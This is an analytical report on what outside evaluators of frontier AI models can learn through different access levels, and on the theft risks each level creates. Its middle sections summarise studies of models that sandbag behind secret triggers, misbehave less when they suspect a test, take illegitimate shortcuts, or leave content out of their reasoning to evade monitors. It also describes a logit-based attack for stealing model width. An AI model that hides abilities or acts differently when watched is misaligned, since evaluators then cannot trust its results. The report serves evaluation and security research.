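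OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, making the attack impossible or more expensive. Nikolić writes that in 2026 providers typically give customers no token probabilities. But evaluators with AL2 access get log-probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues list exposure of a model's width among the risks. A log-probability is a logit minus a number that is the same for every token in the list, so the attack works almost as well with log-probabilities as with logits. However, it needs scores for more than h tokens per prompt. A developer can therefore block its simple form by returning only the top 20, unless the evaluator can also adjust the scores of chosen tokens.

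Adding random noise to the logits is less effective. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) tried this on a toy model with a width of 64 and still found the right width when the noise was about as large as the logits. The error in the recovered weights did grow in proportion to the noise.

Nobody has extended the attack to the layers below, and Khilar's toy model suggests why. In one of its lower layers, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a table could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal their values. Real models are far more complicated, so this example illustrates the difficulty but doesn't prove that the attack must stop at one layer.

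Even an exact width is of little use to a rival. In a traditional model, where every weight takes part in every token, the number of weights is roughly 12 × layers × width². A width of 8,192 therefore gives about 32 billion weights with 40 layers and 64 billion with 80, and the attack does not reveal the number of layers. In a mixture of experts, width is an even weaker guide to the number of weights. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both have a width of 7,168, but one has 671 billion weights and the other about a trillion. Both companies published these figures with the rest of the architecture, so a rival can download a working design.

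### What developers tell evaluators

Data pipelines and training methods are more valuable, and a tester can't work them out from a model's answers. Charnock and colleagues sort the information that a developer might give an evaluator into four types and three levels of disclosure:

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; fields covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Share of material with both peaceful and harmful uses; how much of it got past the filters | Mix of languages and of real and synthetic text; rules for filtering and removing duplicates; use of contractors; methods of making synthetic data |
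| Deployment | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | Private settings for tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Assertions about results and elicitation | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts of attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Safety measures | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Filter design and accuracy; methods for keeping the chain of thought faithful to the model's real reasoning | Direct access to filters; data used to train refusals; rules on staff access |

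The comprehensive entry for training data would probably help a rival most. A developer works out its filtering rules and synthetic data methods by training many trial models and comparing them. If each comparison costs $500,000, a rival who reads a document giving the results of 20 saves up to $10 million and the months the trials would have taken. The rival would save less if the rules suit only the original developer's data, or if open projects have already published something nearly as good. Even then, frontier competitors would learn how the developer's recipe differs from the public ones, which they could not learn by buying access to the model.

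The minimal entries are much less useful to a rival. From a list of excluded topics, a rival can learn what the developer considers dangerous, but not how to train a better model. Customers often extract a model's standing instructions soon after launch, so seeing them early gives only a short head start. The design of the agent software is more useful, because a rival can adapt it to its own model without retraining.

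Expert opinion supports this ranking. Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for learning enough about a developer's process to rebuild its model or make a similar one. They rate the risk as high for access to training data, medium for access to internal test results or a model's internals, and low for querying the model. Test results matter because they show where the developer's models are strong and how they are developing. The ratings are based on workshops and published incidents, not measurements, and Google, which has an interest in the answer, supported the project.

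Hurel and colleagues illustrate what thieves look for with the case of a former Google employee, whom American prosecutors accused in 2025 of stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software behind the company's training centres. The public details do not show whether anyone used the information to copy a model.

Charnock and colleagues' scheme does not list training hardware, the main model's architecture or its reinforcement-learning methods, so even "comprehensive" disclosure could leave out much of what a rival would need. Hurel and colleagues borrow the scheme's labels, AL1 to AL3, but include architecture, weights and the reasons for design choices in AL3, the highest level. An agreement to provide "AL3 access" that doesn't list the items covered could therefore commit a developer to sharing far more than it intended.

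Evaluators often receive very little information from developers. When METR tested an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, a minimal disclosure. Evaluators often can't verify what a developer tells them, and a rival who obtained the same documents would have the same problem.

Charnock and colleagues note that extra information helps an evaluator less in a short test, because there is no time to study it. A short test does not protect the developer, however, since a hostile evaluator can copy a document in minutes and study it for years afterward.

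### Know-how that people carry

Testers also learn by talking to the developer's staff. If a test fails, an engineer may explain that an earlier version had the same fault and describe how the company fixed it. Such remarks rarely appear in documents, so Charnock and colleagues' warning about unwritten knowledge passing between developers applies to training methods as well as safeguards.

The most valuable clues may be about failures, because companies seldom publish the methods they abandoned and rivals have few other ways to learn about them. A tester who knows that one laboratory gave up on a method may steer another away from it without meaning to disclose anything. CAISI's staff gain unusually broad experience of this kind by testing several companies' models, and they may later work for one of those companies or for a competitor.

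A hostile government could exploit such conversations by including engineers from its own country's laboratories in the testing team. These engineers would know which questions to ask and could use the answers when they returned to their normal jobs. What they learned would depend on whom they met, because a company's testing and safety staff may know little about how their colleagues prepare training data.

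No one has measured how much know-how spreads in this way. Evaluators probably have fewer chances to pick it up in an ordinary test than METR had during its study of Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's published report, but people who had already seen that evidence could still remember it.

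## What fine-tuning and access to the model's internals add

In most government tests of unreleased models, evaluators give the model tasks and read what it writes. Evaluators with fine-tuning access can also change the model by training it further, and those with access to its internals can observe or alter its computations. The weights can stay on the developer's servers in both cases.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

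The evaluator uploads a file of examples, each pairing an input with the answer the model should learn to give. It may also choose some settings, such as how many times the training runs through the file. The developer's software usually screens the file for forbidden material, unless the two sides have agreed on unfiltered training. It then calculates the loss on a batch of examples, adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch:

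new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight's gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.0001, the weight falls by 0.00005. Thousands of these small changes can noticeably alter the model's behavior.

Many fine-tuning services leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. In a common version, the adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 table of weights is the product of two thin tables, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. The full table holds about 67 million weights, and the thin ones hold about 262,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. The developer can therefore keep one copy of the model and load a different adapter for each customer.

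When training ends, the evaluator gets the new version's name, a record of how the loss fell and permission to query the model. The developer keeps the original weights, the adapter and the gradients, and also has the evaluator's training file.

### Reading and altering the internals

To read activations, the evaluator sends a text and specifies the layers and tokens. The server runs the model on the text and returns a list of numbers for each requested layer and token. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, recording one list per layer and token for a 1,000-token text produces about 655 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is 1.3 gigabytes, so a practical interface would return a selection or run the evaluator's analysis on the server.

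The numbers mean little until the evaluator has something to compare them with. A common method is to record activations while the model handles examples of a known kind, such as honest and dishonest statements, and to train a simple detector, or probe, to tell them apart:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. A high score on a new text suggests that the model's internal state resembles its state during the dishonest examples.

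An evaluator who can also change activations can test what a pattern in them does. Researchers call this steering. Suppose a vector v of length 1 tracks the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Replacing an activation vector a with a − (a · v)v removes the part of a that lies along v. If a is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and the model continues its computation with the new values.

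Gradients show how much an output would change if the evaluator slightly altered an input or an activation. The evaluator can use them to search for inputs that cause a failure more efficiently than by guessing.

### The 2024 argument against black-box tests

The best-known case for going beyond questions and answers is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It argues that black-box tests are unreliable for finding rare failures, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try and testers have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box testers also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it.

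Casper and colleagues also described "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. They saw this as a way to get most of the benefit of full access without the risk of a leak.

Part of the paper's argument is weaker now. Some evaluators can test models with the filters switched off. Models that write out their reasoning at length also became common after the paper appeared, and an evaluator who can read that reasoning knows much more about why a model failed than a black-box tester did in early 2024.

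Access to internals has changed less. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that developers still often limited outside evaluators to black-box access. Evaluators have had more success obtaining documents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's internal report for METR. They worked from that report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication. They expected future terms to differ because Anthropic had since announced a change in what it gives independent evaluators.

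### Abilities that prompting missed

Experiments support the claim that prompting can miss much of what a model can do. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of suppressing a small open model's knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge by prompting the model or by changing its weights or activations. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test, and the most successful suppression method lowered the score to 26%, close to guessing. The best prompts raised it only to 28%, while the best change to the weights or activations raised it to 66%.

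Fine-tuning also tended to recover more than the best prompts did in the other models studied. Che and colleagues conclude that it can give a cautious estimate of what prompts not yet invented might achieve. This gives evaluators a strong reason to ask for fine-tuning access even if customers will never have it.

It is harder to tell whether a model is hiding an ability at all. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other team had to find those two.

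The model called Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the testers.

The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. They then had another 80 in which they could also train the models. In total that is a week's work for six people, similar to the time some evaluators get before a launch.

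| Model | Truth | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on many tasks | Harmless (wrong) | Hiding (right) |
| Oak | Hid hacking ability | Hiding (right) | Not hiding (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless | Hiding (wrong) | Hiding (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless | Hiding (wrong) | Not hiding (right) |
| Yew | Harmless | Hiding (wrong) | Hiding (wrong) |

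Based on tests that involved no training of the models, the testers declared Cedar the only model fit for release. They changed their minds after fine-tuning it on a single worked example of a task greatly raised its scores. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak's hacking tasks. A later analysis found that one example would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

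A higher score after training does not prove that a model was hiding ability. Baobab, a harmless model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Oak gained 35 points, but the secret trigger raised its score by only 13, so the gain from training overstated how much it had hidden. Training therefore gives better evidence of how well a model can do than of why it did badly before.

The probes correctly pointed to deception in Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives triggered them in Baobab, and the testers did not trust them enough to act on their results. A government with only a week to use its access to activations might face the same difficulty.

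The contest's final round involved only one team of testers and five models, too few to give a reliable detection rate. The testers also had the models' weights, although in principle they could have done the same work through a hosted service that accepts very small training files. An earlier study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), also found that a few good examples were often enough to recover a hidden ability. When testers had no examples but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

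In all three studies, researchers had hidden the ability on purpose. Frontier developers normally want their models to do well, and a helpful-only version may show most of its dangerous abilities without further training. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of how much prompting misses in an unreleased frontier model.

### Models that suspect a test

By 2026 evaluators had another reason to want deeper access, because many models could notice signs that they were being tested and some behaved differently when they did. In 96% of runs in a pre-launch test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

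A rate this high makes ordinary comparison difficult. In 500 runs, the model would act without that thought in only about 20. If it misbehaved in half of those, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. The 20 runs might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as by having simpler tasks.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete guide to their thinking. The same news report describes GPT-6 Astra solving mathematics problems without writing out any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*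 (2026) concludes that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and a small experiment suggests that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence calling the task part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without that sentence and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

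This experiment needed only black-box access, because it is easy to tell a model that it is in a test. It is much harder to persuade a suspicious model that it is not in one. One approach is to make tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that simulating a coding agent at work inside an AI company substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. Realism does not seem to have solved the problem, given the 96% figure from a year later, although the tests may not be comparable.

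With deeper access, a tester can directly alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research's policy paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An ordinary test would therefore have measured little more than half the misbehaviour that the model showed without those thoughts. In a separate comparison, adding such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

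Activations can reveal a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unwritten awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Apollo Research asks developers to give evaluators at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with weaker safeguards, and activations. It says outside evaluators should also be able to use any method the developer has for suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. They should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo suggests using isolated environments to protect the developer's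 secrets.

Apollo Research is in the business of evaluating models and would benefit from these rules, but its reasoning is sound for tests of honesty and obedience. Even developers with full access have not established how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts their results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internals linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

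The case is weaker for tests of skill, which are the main concern of the American and British programmes. A model that detects a likely test may still use its full ability to break into the practice network. Taylor and colleagues thought in 2025 that basic monitoring would probably catch a current model that underperformed on purpose. AISI's later findings cast some doubt on that, but they are not evidence that frontier models are hiding their hacking ability from governments.

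### What a rival would gain

A hostile evaluator could use the same access to have a version of the model trained for its own work, such as reading documents in its language or operating its agencies' software. It would have that version only for as long as the test lasted. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, but an evaluator that already has a helpful-only model gains little from that.

The developer can read the training file, so the file would expose the rival's interests. A state that trained the model to attack a particular kind of network would reveal that target to an American company. It could send vaguer examples, but the resulting model would be less useful. Customers can fine-tune some released models, as they could with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. If a developer plans to sell fine-tuning for the tested model on similar terms, pre-release access mainly lets the rival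 start earlier.

Fine-tuning would also give a rival a better estimate of the most the model can do. That estimate would help the rival decide whether to steal the weights, since a thief could fine-tune the stolen model too. If a model scores 40% with good prompts and 70% after fine-tuning, a rival who saw only the first score would underestimate how much the weights are worth stealing. An honest evaluator could use the same result to warn how much damage a theft would do.

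A rival could learn more about the model's structure from activations than from token scores. If the interface covers every layer, the rival can count the layers and read off the width, which together give the approximate size of a traditional model. To estimate the size of a mixture-of-experts model, the rival would also need to see how the model selects among its experts. Activations would not reveal the training methods or data, and Chinese laboratories already have working designs of their own.

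Activations could make distillation more efficient, because the student can learn to match the teacher's internal state as well as its words:

loss = Σₜ ‖P sₜ − aₜ‖²

Here aₜ is the teacher's list of activations at token t, sₜ is the student's, and P is a matrix that converts one width to the other. Researchers have trained small models this way for years, often with a student that resembles its teacher. How much the method would help a rival's frontier model is unknown. It also requires a lot of data. For a test that produces 100 million tokens, the activations would fill about 1.6 terabytes for one layer and about 131 terabytes for all 80. A developer would notice an export of that size and could cap it. A less noticeable option is to fine-tune the teacher to explain its answers in whatever form best suits the student, then collect ordinary text.

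Unrestricted access to internals could even help a rival approximate the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients might allow an evaluator to recover some of a model's parameters. In the simplest case, one step of the model multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, and anyone who sees enough different inputs and their outputs can solve for the table. This is much harder through an interface that shows only the state between layers, because each layer combines several tables with other operations. No public study has rebuilt a frontier model this way, but a developer should still restrict an interface that exposes every step much more tightly than one that returns only a probe's score.

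### What remains when access ends

When the developer closes the account, the rival can no longer run the model or the version it fine-tuned. Even a leaked adapter would be useless without the original weights, because it contains only changes to them. Probes and steering directions fit only one model's activations, so the rival would have to build new ones for any other model.

After the test, the rival keeps its scores, the transcripts and any activations it recorded. A model trained on these records may imitate the tested model in the areas they cover, but the rival cannot query the tested model again when the new one fails at something else. The rival also keeps its own training examples, which it can use to fine-tune a downloadable model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could have done that without the test, but after the test it would know how much the same examples had improved a stronger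 model.

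## What changes when the evaluator holds the weights

An evaluator with a copy of the weights can keep running the model on its own machines for years after the test ends, without the developer's knowledge. It can ask as many questions as its hardware allows, and train the model on data it would never show to a foreign company. If an experiment spoils the model, the evaluator can start again from the original copy. The developer has no logs of this use. It can ask for the weights back but cannot check that the evaluator has deleted every copy.

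Most other information from a test loses value when the model goes on sale. A copy of the weights still gives the rival a head start after launch, because customers of a closed model never get the weights. The head start lasts until the rival has an equally good model from another source. Except for ordinary use, which the rival could have bought as a customer, almost all of the copy's value is also a gain the rival would not otherwise have had.

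### How long a model takes to send

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An intruder with a connection that carries one gigabit per second could take the whole model in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours.

If the machine can send out only one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days, or 500 if the thief compresses each weight to half a byte. During a four-week test, a thief would get 28 gigabytes, which is less than 3% of the model and too little to run.

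This limit would hardly affect an honest evaluator, because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, one gigabyte holds 250 million tokens, more than twice the output of the 500-task test estimated earlier. Activations are much larger, and saving them for every layer of a single 1,000-token text would exceed the daily limit.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND of how to protect weights from theft, includes hardware that enforces such limits in the second-highest of its five security levels. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were both ineffective and very disruptive.

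Part of the disagreement may come from scale. Suppose a server generates 5,000 tokens per second, or about 1.7 gigabytes of text a day. A commercial service with 10,000 such servers sends out 17 terabytes a day, and a thief who could hide one terabyte of weights in that traffic would need only 6% of one day's total. A test on one or two servers produces far too little text to hide that much data.

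A network limit doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a one-terabyte drive and carrying it out in a pocket, so the developer also has to control who and what enters the room. If the evaluator owns the machines, it sets the limits, and they no longer protect the developer from the evaluator.

### What a copy contains

The copy can do everything the tested model can do. The developer's filters are separate software and do not come with it. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the holder can remove it by fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that used small adapters to remove it from Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They also describe WormGPT, a tool for criminals. Its maker claimed to have fine-tuned a downloadable model on material about malware.

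According to RAND, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use stolen weights. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, since the number and dimensions of the tables show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and whether it is a mixture of experts. Other details, such as the exact order of some operations, might take trial and error.

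Running a model costs very little compared with training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

A rival could also train the copy further on its own data, or start reinforcement learning from a model that already succeeds at tasks where the rival's models always fail. It would still need good practice environments and a way to check answers, but it would skip the most expensive part of the work.

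Distillation also becomes easier, because whoever holds the weights gets the full reasoning and every token probability, and can have the model grade a student model's answers for as long as training lasts. At 5,000 tokens per second, one server would take about 60 days to generate 26 billion tokens, the assumed size of MiniMax's campaign against Claude. The developer could not slow the process or alter the answers. But a rival that has the weights has less reason to distil the model, except to make a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

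A copy would also help a rival attack people who use the public model. The rival could use gradients to search for jailbreaks, or for hidden instructions that take over an agent, with unlimited attempts and no account for the developer to suspend. An attack that works on the copy would probably work on the public model too, unless the developer's filters catch it or the developer has changed the model since.

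### What a copy leaves out

The weights contain no record of how the developer trained the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, explains that a developer's methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff. Access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model, but it would not reveal the filtering rules for the training data or the experiments that failed.

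A rival with only the weights would therefore have one model but not the methods used to train it, which it would need to build the next. The model's original developer may release a better one within months. Methods also improve quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, matching the stolen model after two years would take an eighth of the original computing power, so the theft would save the rival much less computing power by then.

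The evaluator's copy can remain dangerous after the developer has replaced the model with a newer one. If the copy can break into today's networks, it can keep doing so until their owners improve their defences.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weights and methods as separate assets that may need different levels of protection. Methods are harder to protect because someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation. A hostile evaluator with both the weights and contact with the developer's engineers would gain more than from either alone, because the engineers could explain methods that the weights only partly reveal.

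### The hardware needed to run it

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1.128 terabytes of memory, according to longform.social, so a one-terabyte model just fits. That leaves little room for the data the model must store for each conversation, so two servers would be more practical. A small team could do useful research with that setup.

Serving more users takes more servers. The example below uses invented user numbers to compare a government office whose staff use the model heavily with a company that sells it to the public. It assumes that each eight-chip server generates 5,000 tokens per second across all its users, and that busy hours need three times the average capacity.

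| | Government office | Mass market |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 100 million |
| Tokens per user per day | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Average tokens per second | 58,000 | 116 million |
| Servers | 35 | 69,000 |
| Chips | 280 | 556,000 |

China could easily supply the computing power for the office but would struggle to supply it for the mass market. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The estimated capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at about the same speed, so the office would need about 0.3% of Horinger's capacity and the mass market about seven times its capacity.

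SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Half its chips could serve the imaginary mass market. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a regularly updated record of the site, projects growth to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current size.

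China's shortage of chips therefore limits what a rival could earn from stolen weights much more than it limits what Chinese intelligence services could do with them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Yet on the assumptions above, 1% of Horinger could run about 10,000 agents at once, each writing 50 tokens per second. Huawei's chips and software might be less efficient than the example assumes, but even 1,000 agents would be a large hacking team.

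### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-known loss of model weights began when Meta shared them with researchers. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case.

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the files. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's confidential AI model. The files spread over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes, which can be sent in 17 minutes at one gigabit per second.

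Meta told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get round the approval process, and defended its approach as a balance between openness and responsibility. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or a restricted environment of its own. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. The researchers took Alpaca down soon after release because it gave wrong and troubling answers, but nobody could take down LLaMA itself.

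Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure. That describes Meta's part, but whoever posted the link did so deliberately. For a developer choosing whom to trust with weights, the case shows that one recipient's breach is enough to cause a permanent loss of control over them.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA is weaker evidence about governments, because an evaluator could keep a single copy on an isolated network and give only a few dozen people access. Meta also had less to lose from a leak than a company whose business is selling access to its models. RAND counts one case, "and arguably two", in which the public obtained one of the best models of its time through a leak. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

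### RAND's five security levels

A 2024 RAND study, based on interviews with 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. These methods include exploiting unknown software flaws, using stolen passwords, bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and armed break-ins. Some cost little. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another.

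RAND then defines five levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs; more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; outside security reviews |
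| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; no personal devices near the machines; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in use; eight layers |

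In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed widely about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also argued over whether a developer must cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

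No one seems to have published an audit that grades the leading developers against these levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers "might already" be taking the measures at the lower levels. That guess is about basic security and gives no reason to think any developer could keep out a determined state.

Giving an evaluator the weights creates a second target for thieves. RAND's list of attacks includes stealing from less secure copies and exploiting access that the organisation itself has approved. Suppose the weights have a 2% chance each year of being stolen from the developer and a 10% chance of being stolen from the evaluator. If the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of theft is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8%, and most of that risk comes from the evaluator.

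A friendly government might protect the weights better than the developer, since SL5 calls for the level of protection that governments give top-secret intelligence. But RAND also names several American intelligence agencies among the well-defended organisations that have suffered serious breaches. If the evaluator belongs to a hostile state, its security does not help the developer, because that state already has the weights.

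### Whether any government tester has received closed weights

No public record shows that a government evaluator has received the weights of a closed frontier model. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements mentions no transfer of weights, though a classified arrangement could exist. Anyone, including a government evaluator, can download the weights of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

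Evaluators also have little technical need for a copy of the weights, because they can fine-tune a model or read its activations on the developer's servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) favored having evaluators work on site, but considered that unfeasible at the time.

The closest public case is at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from three laboratories. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network to speed up national security research. The model was there for research rather than evaluation, and OpenAI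 had already released it to customers that April.

Venado shows that a developer will let a closed model run on hardware owned by a government it trusts. Laboratory staff may still be unable to copy the weights, because a developer can encrypt them and keep the keys. Protecting the weights while the model runs requires confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a sealed-off area. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as the next step in protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

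## What each restriction on a test protects and what it costs

When the weights stay on the developer's servers, the terms of the test determine what an evaluator can learn. Each restriction keeps something from the developer's rivals but makes some findings harder to reach. Hurel and colleagues sort the available controls into technical (such as isolated machines), procedural (such as vetting staff), and contractual (such as a promise to delete data). They make the developer responsible for the technical controls and usually hold both sides responsible for the rest.

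A hostile government evaluator would not feel bound by a contract, so the developer can rely only on technical controls and on procedures it carries out itself.

### The version of the model and where it runs

If the developer withholds the helpful-only version, the evaluator can't easily collect answers to harmful requests or use the model to attack someone during the test. But refusals may then hide the model's abilities, so the evaluator may report a dangerous model as a weak one. People would discover the mistake if someone jailbroke the public model and it did something the evaluator had reported it couldn't do. As a narrower restriction, the developer can remove refusals only in the field being tested, so that a version for hacking tests still refuses biological requests.

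An evaluator given only one checkpoint can't see how fast the model was improving or check whether late changes affected the results. If the released model scores very differently on the same tasks, the evaluator tested an unrepresentative version.

Running the model on the developer's machines makes the weights harder to steal and lets the developer end access. The developer can also watch for outgoing traffic much larger than the test's text, which would be a sign of theft. If the evaluator owns the machines, the developer may never see any sign, because a state that has copied the weights has no reason to publish them. But using the developer's machines may force the evaluator to leave out classified questions, because the developer could see them.

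For a hacking test, the developer can put the evaluator's practice network on the same isolated machines, with no internet access. The model then can't reach real people, which it did in AISI's July 2026 runs. But the testers have to supply every tool the model might try to download, and a missing one can lower its score. Failed downloads in the logs would show which tools were missing.

### What the tester sees and how much

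Hiding the chain of thought protects the output that is probably most useful for distillation, but makes it harder for testers to see why a model failed or whether it treated the task as a possible test. As a compromise, testers could read the reasoning on screens in a controlled room and take away only short excerpts, though someone could still photograph a screen.

Hurel and colleagues also list output watermarking as a protection against theft. In a common method, the software slightly favours a secret half of the vocabulary each time it picks a token. Ordinary text would contain about 5,000 favoured tokens in every 10,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the watermark raises the number to 5,500, the excess is ten standard deviations, too large to be chance, so the developer can recognise leaked transcripts. Paraphrasing weakens the signal, however, and the altered choice of tokens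 may slightly change the test results.

Returning scores for only the top 20 tokens, with no way to adjust them, blocks the known way of finding the model's width, but it also prevents the evaluator from measuring how close the model came to giving an answer outside the top 20. Repeated attempts to move unlikely tokens into the top 20 would be a warning sign.

Activations reveal more about the model's structure. To prevent their bulk export, the developer can run the evaluator's probes on its own servers and return only the scores, but this makes unexpected results harder to investigate. If a probe gives high scores to both honest and dishonest statements, the evaluator needs the activations to find out why.

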